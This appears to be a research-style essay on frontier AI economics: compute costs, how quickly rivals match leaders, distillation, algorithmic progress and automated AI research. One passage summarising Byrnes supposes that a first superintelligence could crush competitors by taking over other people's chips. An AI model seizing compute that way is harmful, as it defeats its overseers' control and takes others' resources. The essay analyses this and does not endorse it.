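Growth in the market explains part of this. Under the √(S/F) rule, sales would have to grow as fast as costs, which have risen 3.5-fold a year, to support the same number of firms. Anthropic's sales have grown faster than that. Its annualised revenue rose about tenfold in 2025, then from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and had reportedly reached almost $45 billion by May. Anthropic is only one company, and some of its customers presumably came from rivals, but developers clearly have much more revenue to share than they did in 2023.

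Investors have also funded AI developers ahead of revenue. Private investment in American AI companies came to $285.9 billion in 2025, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI studied Anthropic's plans and judged that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Woodward and Rogoyski are more worried. They point out that borrowing is far ahead of earnings and that a loss of confidence could put some developers out of business. If they are right, the current number of developers depends partly on investors' optimism.

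Revenue from other businesses also helps some developers pay for AI development. Half of the 12 developers on the list of models above 10^25 FLOP (Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco) are large companies that earn their money from other businesses. Meta can also use the same chips to choose what people see on Instagram, which reduces the risk of buying too many. The other half started as specialised AI companies, so this revenue can't fully explain how developers pay for frontier models. Cloud companies have invested in several of these specialised companies, though. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, was $8 billion.

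Governments have so far added few developers. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no middle-sized country could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy, and propose that such countries pool their resources. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, 500,000 chips would provide somewhat less computing power than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, even if each were two or three times as powerful as an H100. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that nearly all countries can hope to control how they run and use models, but not to train new ones as fast as the leaders.

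Much of the apparent growth in the number of developers comes from old capabilities becoming cheaper. Matsuoka estimates that a developer can match the previous generation of leading models for about a fortieth of the cost of a new one, mainly by building on open-weight models and distilling from stronger ones. By 2030, the cost of matching the previous generation could fall towards $5 million, and a new leading model could cost several thousand times as much. The number of developers above a fixed capability standard will therefore keep rising even if only two companies can still afford to build the next model.

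The number of developers that have reached GPT-4's scale grew from one to 12 while the cost of the leading training run multiplied. This is less puzzling than it first appears because the two facts concern different groups of companies. About five companies spend at the leaders' level, and three of them are ahead on quality. This is roughly what economic theory would predict for a fast-growing market where firms compete by spending more, but it doesn't confirm the theory, since a few years of heavy investment could temporarily produce the same number.

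The leading group may shrink. The computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. Epoch AI calculates that if the two had 20 percent of the total and kept up this pace, they would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80 percent within five. It seems premature to call Meta and xAI "former AI labs", as Matsuoka does on the grounds that both have begun to rent out chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta is building one more than twice that size.

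Newcomers are also at a disadvantage when they start serving customers. Memory prices rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Matsuoka calculates that answering requests on newly bought hardware costs 3.2 times as much as on chips that an established company has already paid off. The established company can therefore profit at prices that would lose the newcomer money. The calculation covers only the text-generation stage, and Matsuoka expects the ratio to fall to about 1.9 in 2027 before rising again.

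But the leaders' spending can't keep multiplying forever. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if total spending on AI hardware more than doubles each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending levels off, the cost of entry will rise less steeply, and a growing market could support more developers, provided they can still get chips.

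## How quickly AI developers match one another

The number of companies near the frontier doesn't show how long the first to reach a new capability remains the only one with it. In Bostrom's examples of past technology races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. Since 2020, the gaps between AI developers have mostly been at the short end of that range, though a gap's measured length can change a good deal depending on whether one counts from when a company finishes a model or when it releases it.

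### GPT-3 and its followers

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Cottier found that DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December of that year, a lag of seven months. Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3, but it took 23 months, finishing OPT-175B in May 2022. The independent research collective EleutherAI also tried but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote. Most developers who matched GPT-3 made small changes to known methods and trained models on a similar scale, rather than trying to reproduce it exactly. Cottier counted nine such models before OPT-175B.

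DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so publication dates alone would put it 19 months behind OpenAI instead of seven. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months earlier and OpenAI four months earlier, and that both waited partly to delay wide access. If GPT-3 was ready four months before OpenAI published it, DeepMind was about 11 months behind.

Money was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on compute for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million in total, partly because its chips were up to six times as efficient. On the average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

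Skill was the next biggest obstacle, and money could partly make up for a lack of it. With a total compute budget of $2 million, a developer would have needed engineers and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes, and a team of about four people with two years' combined experience training large language models would have been enough. Unpublished knowledge was hardly an obstacle, because most of the necessary insights were public.

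DeepMind and Google already had the money, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they were held up because they had not realised how useful it would be, or how predictably larger models improve. They learned this from GPT-3, so they were followers in an important sense, even though they copied no weights or outputs. Cottier's best guess is that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have found one or the other after six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months.

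### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent model trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. Several rivals had similar models within six months.

| Developer | Reasoning model | Release | Days after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
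| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | about 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

These models varied in quality. Google's first attempt was weaker than o1, but it released the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. In mathematics, R1 scored about as well as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released only 46 days earlier.

OpenAI disclosed that o1 learned through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, and that it did better with more time to reason. But OpenAI kept the training method secret and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning, so rivals could not simply train their own models on the full reasoning.

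DeepSeek found a fairly simple way to train a model to reason. It gave its existing language model, V3, problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers, working code and following a set format. Nobody had to write out examples of good reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then collected thousands of more readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, trained the model on a selection of its best answers together with other text, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

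Moonshot published a similarly simple method within days of DeepSeek, which suggests that any team with a strong base model could have found it. But both companies were working after OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model, so we can't tell how many teams would have tried without that news. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that the training data for V3, R1's base model, included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models. R1 is therefore good evidence that a rival can reconstruct a secret method from an outline, but weaker evidence that a rival can discover one independently.

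Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team also came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only its broad design. The team's program scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 percent.

Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the 165 days between that announcement and the release of its own reasoning model improving the model or deciding when to release it. However, OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so Anthropic could have been much more than two weeks behind.

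### The leading closed models

By 2026, the largest developers were often only weeks apart. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into a single score. Four developers released models scoring above 155 within nine weeks. The first were OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later and Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April. The models' scores differ by less than the margin of error, so their ranking by score means little.

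A two-week lag is too short for copying. A rival that knew exactly how to reproduce a new model on release day would still have to train its own, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Google must have been well into its work on Gemini 3.1 Pro before it could test either of the models released on 5 February, though it could still have learned from earlier models or from staff who had moved between the companies.

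### Open-weight models

Most regular measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Open-weight developers are rarely the leader's closest rivals, so the lag they measure is usually longer than the lag between the leader and the next developer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well and when the open model's weights were released. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had appeared and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.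 Earlier lags include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The delay in releasing weights explains some of this lag. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Moonshot itself was therefore 52 days behind. Raschka cautions that companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

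Other measures from 2026 give longer lags, especially in cybersecurity.

| Measure | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (November) | 64 days |
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index (average since January, published in May) | 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity (mid-2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity (October) | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly (September) | about 7 months |
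| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The two specialised results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and shows a longer lag on the private ones. This may be because some developers tune their models to questions they can see in advance. A short lag on a public test could therefore overstate how close the followers are.

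The lag also seems longer on longer tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that on 70 short tasks the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

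Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that their lag peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. These starting points are less than a month apart, but the lag shrank by several months between them because DeepSeek released R1, which added reasoning, 25 days after V3. The lag grows when leaders make an advance and shrinks when followers catch up, so a trend that starts at either extreme is not very informative.

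### How much of the lead is secret knowledge

If leading developers are ahead mainly because of secret methods, a rival could spend as much as they do and still fail to match them. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and adjusted for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute from each model's size and amount of training data.

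They then fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β0 + β · log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly and C is its training compute. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, keeps the predicted score between zero and 100 percent. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it measures technical progress that all developers share. The term ν, the "secret sauce", is the same for every model from one developer. The term ε is whatever the other terms can't explain about a particular model.

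The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. The other terms can also be converted into compute using β. Shared progress raised the log-odds by 0.69 between the first period and the last, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match a typical score from late 2024.

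Across all the models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the differences in scores, developers for about 14 percent and shared progress for about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so a leading company evidently can't apply its best methods equally well every time.

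Mertens and colleagues also broke down two changes over the period, the rise in the top score and the fall in the compute that a major developer needed to score 15 percent. The lower rows give each factor's contribution in log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
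| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the extra compute was enough to explain the whole improvement. The study estimated that compute accounted for 77 percent of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88 percent at the end. Below the frontier, secret and shared methods mattered about equally, and together they made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included.

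Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest developer advantages, at about 61 times the efficiency of small developers, while DeepSeek's is only 2.3 times. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate it, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. The compute figures exclude the compute used for those larger models. Part of the measured advantage therefore comes from distillation, and a developer without a stronger model to learn from could not have done the same.

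The estimates are least reliable for the leading frontier companies. OpenAI's coefficient implies that it is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the margin of error runs from a fifth of their efficiency to several hundred times it. The compute figures for many closed models are also outsiders' guesses. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, still most of the improvement. Compute also remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most speculative estimates.

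More seriously, the study leaves out reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. Adding the ten excluded models made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The regression also can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods that lead a company to buy more of it. For example, if a laboratory secretly finds out how to keep a very large training run stable and then trains a very large model, the regression attributes the improvement to compute.

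In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that training at great scale gives no lasting advantage. The main evidence is that DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for less than $6 million. But that figure covers little more than the final training run of the underlying V3 model and leaves out earlier experiments.

### Distillation

Shared methods probably can't explain why followers with much less compute are only a few months behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both increase their compute fivefold a year, and shared methods make compute 3.5 times as effective each year, roughly the rate Mertens and colleagues found. The follower's effective compute then grows 17.5-fold a year, and it reaches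 the leader's present level in ln(10)/ln(17.5) years, or nearly ten months. To be only four months behind, the follower would need some other source to raise its effective compute almost fourfold.

Distillation might help a follower catch up, because it can train its model on a stronger one's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. Chinese companies have since built software to automate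 the process.

The American and Chinese governments disagree about distillation. In September 2026, American authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

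Moonshot says that Kimi K3 owes its performance mainly to original design changes. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that a company can't learn a new training algorithm or network design from another model's answers. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released no new flagship models for about two months, which critics took as a sign of dependence. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came close to the frontier, and She Zongming regards this as a clear counterexample. But Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences improved, and two-month gaps between major releases are not unusual, so the counterexample is weaker than it looks.

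Epoch AI's rough estimate falls between the two positions. Across a broad range of skills, distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. The savings can be much larger on a single test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 73 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80 percent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29 percent. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning to reason well on varied tasks, and notes that leaders could keep their best models to themselves.

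The ten-month calculation requires a saving of about several times, so distillation could plausibly account for most of the difference between ten months and four. But the calculation assumes that a follower has exactly a tenth of the leader's compute, and better engineering could have the same effect as distillation, so this does not show that the American official is right.

### When a short lag means independence

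Developers may have similar capabilities because they read the same papers and hire from the same group of researchers. Followers may also copy the leader, or a predictable method may give similar results to everyone who can pay for it. If the leader hid its models, only the copying would stop. Rivals who rely on published research or a predictable method would probably still catch up, unless the leader had been publishing that research.

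The largest developers look mostly independent in this sense. The four that passed 155 on Epoch AI's index in early 2026 also had the most compute at the end of 2025, as one would expect if the method is predictable. Their work must also have overlapped, since they finished only weeks apart.

Many of the smaller developers look more like fast followers. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that many Chinese companies came close to the best open-weight models in only six months, and that some started work on such models only after DeepSeek's success. They could learn from DeepSeek's papers and weights. If the leaders cut off access to their models and everyone stopped publishing, these companies might fall much further behind, while the lag between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might hardly change at first.

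It is harder to say what would happen if a leader made an advance on the scale of o1 and kept it secret. OpenAI's rivals reconstructed its method within months, but only after the announcement had shown them what to look for. Cottier's study of GPT-3 is one of the few attempts to estimate how long a developer would have gone unmatched if it had kept its work secret. Its range of one to 18 months covers most of the lags that researchers have measured since.

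## Whether new ideas could replace large computing budgets

The developers that matched one another within months were all building language models, which improve with more data and compute. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a different kind of system to overtake language models. He thinks they will never become artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially everything, and that somebody will eventually find a learning algorithm that can achieve it with very little hardware.

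### A brain-like algorithm

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. In his account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units that run more or less a single learning algorithm, starting from random settings. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that a fairly simple recipe for general intelligence exists but nobody has found it yet.

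A system that followed this recipe would learn differently from a language model. Language models gain abilities quickly by imitating human writing, but Byrnes thinks this leaves them with a ceiling near existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the effort would go into reaching human level, and very little more would take it far beyond. His guesses are:

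- training such a system from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming chip, and a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022;
- going from a system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions;
- that last stretch would take at most about two years, and might happen within a single training run;
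- all this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

There would be little warning. The new approach would attract hardly any attention or money while language models did everything better, and its developers would probably still be testing it when it became superintelligent.

Byrnes thinks that once people know the method, tens of thousands of actors will be able to train such a system. But he expects the first superintelligence to be able to crush its competitors, for instance by taking over other people's chips and using them to gain more. So even if many actors could develop such a system, quite possibly only the first to do so would matter.

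How long the first team goes without competitors depends partly on what it publishes. Byrnes says people are now doing the relevant research openly, experimenting with toy models and posting their results. Many groups might therefore start the remaining work from nearly the same point. If that work takes a week, the group that starts first will probably win, but if it takes 30 person-years, a richer rival that reads the same paper could overtake the discoverers.

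One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. The example shows that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time, even when people have good reasons to look for it.

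Readers raised other objections in comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. One pointed out that several newer network designs match the transformer without substantially beating it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the designs might all share a limitation that the brain lacks. A third thought that only Byrnes's intuition supported the claim that a small, little-noticed group would suddenly reach advanced AI.

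The third criticism seems right about the hardware estimate. Even if the brain's algorithm is simple, it could need a great deal of computation, as the simple recipe behind language models does. But the estimate could be far too low and large budgets could still be unnecessary. Another reader estimated the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. The leading training run of 2025 cost about 2,500 times the $200,000 figure.

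### The laboratories betting on research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), makes a milder version of the case. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of data is finite, and he doubts that scaling up another hundredfold would transform what models can do. He thinks their basic weakness is that they generalise far worse than people, and gives the example of a teenager, who learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt.

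Sutskever therefore expects a return to research, though "just with big computers." He noted that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two chips for training, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only after seeing it work with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

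SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Sutskever argued that SSI's research budget was closer to its rivals' than the totals suggest, because they spend heavily on serving customers, sales staff and product features. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides this money among many projects, and that a company trying something different doesn't need the largest possible scale to show that its approach works.

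Sutskever would not describe SSI's method, except to say that it concerns generalisation. He imagines a system that keeps learning after its release, like a bright 15-year-old who knows little but can take up any job. Other laboratories have also raised large sums to try something different. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in 2025 to build AI that people can customise and work alongside. Yann LeCun left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict how situations develop instead of predicting text. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026.

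These sums are small beside OpenAI's budget, but they are more than a small team in an ordinary laboratory would need. Investors who back the insight-driven route evidently still expect it to require a lot of hardware, or at least very expensive researchers. Sutskever doesn't expect a successful company's product to reveal how it works, but rivals will know that something different is possible and start looking for it. As with OpenAI's o1, knowing this might help them a good deal.

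### Where the gains from better methods come from

The history of language models offers a partial test, because researchers can measure how much computing past ideas saved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If those savings were available at every scale, small developers would have gained as much as large ones.

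In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the savings to particular inventions. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the components together saved a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate results would give.

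They then compared transformers with the design they replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to a typical computing budget for a notable model in 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

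The scaling formula L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α) shows how this can happen. A method that only lowers A saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. A method that raises the exponent from α to α′ saves a factor proportional to

C^(1 − α/α′)

which grows with the budget C. If the exponent rises from 0.08 to 0.10, for example, a budget 10,000 times as large makes the saving about six times as large.

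Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny budget, the whole decade's progress may have produced only about a 20-fold gain. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. Such ideas are also hard to recognise early, since a method that would greatly improve a very large model may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small one.

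The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 350-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond what the researchers tested. It is also sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM. They left out reasoning models and ran no experiments on training data. Ho and colleagues had also considered changes in the exponents, but judged from historical results that the effect was negligible.

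*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight model families, counting the compute behind the original paper on each. A team with eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them. A quarter required almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing these sometimes took many chips for a short time.

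These estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything closed developers have kept secret. The total computation required also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of it. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. At the 2025 price that Byrnes's reader gave, that much computation would cost roughly $670,000, which is a lot for a university group but which a company like SSI could easily afford.

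Barnett's and Gundlach's results are compatible. The transformer was the most valuable idea on Gundlach's list, and Barnett estimates that its original experiments used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with eight chips. A small team could have discovered it, but developers needed a large computing budget to get most of its benefit. On this evidence, an idea can come from almost anywhere without displacing the few leading companies, especially if its discoverers publish it.

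### How far thought can replace experiments

A small team could make up for a lack of compute if good researchers needed fewer experiments. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can take the place of another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

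Here K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, extra labour can largely replace missing compute. When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute limits what researchers can achieve, however many there are. Suppose both inputs have equal weight, and a laboratory gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more compute.

| σ | Research effort grows |
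|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330-fold |
| 1 | about 32-fold |
| 0.5 | just under twofold |
| close to 0 | hardly at all |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

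But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. Those models were growing so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this kind instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Data from the same companies therefore provide evidence for both the top and bottom rows of the table.

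The data are too limited to show which of them is right. They contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same company and year puts experiments at 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs at 10 percent. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

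Papers from 2026 have not settled whether new ideas could replace large computing budgets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say it is unclear whether experiments must grow as frontier models do. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and they may get better at it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt such predictions, because small experiments may undervalue the most valuable ideas.

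### When AI does the research

Until recently this depended on how many people a laboratory could hire, but AI systems now do part of the work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Byrnes had expected language models to remain tools, like a search engine or a programming library, and never become autonomous researchers. These figures count against that forecast, but not against his belief that a better algorithm exists.

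If AI could do all the research, progress might accelerate without any new chips. Whitfill and Wu describe algorithmic efficiency A as growing at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ captures whether ideas become easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, captures how well researchers can work in parallel. The argument for a software-only acceleration then runs as follows:

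1. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to A.
2. If labour can replace experimental compute, research effort F also grows roughly in proportion to A.
3. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), and it speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1.
4. If labour can't replace compute, F stops growing. Progress speeds up only if φ alone exceeds 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

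λ represents the limits on parallel work. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for results. Sutskever expects diminishing returns from copies of himself, since a team needs people who think differently. Some steps can't be divided up at all. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, though developers can keep improving a finished model in the meantime.

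When φ is below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if there were no other bottleneck. Most of the dispute is about whether there would be one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models in more detail how AI takes over research tasks, but it also leaves out the possibility that a lack of compute for experiments or training stops the process.

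Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close developers are to making the process self-sustaining. They calculate that this will happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from AI in 2026. Scores on the index had risen about 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was probably close to nothing, so each point added about 9 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the effect of each point is increasing.

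*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) bears more directly on whether thought can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 human experts. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Models' efficiency on this measure had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

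A laboratory that is 2.3 times as efficient needs about 43 percent of the compute to get the same results. This is evidence that better judgement can replace some experiments, at least on tasks like these eight, but it does not show that judgement can replace the large experiments needed to test whether an idea still works at the frontier.

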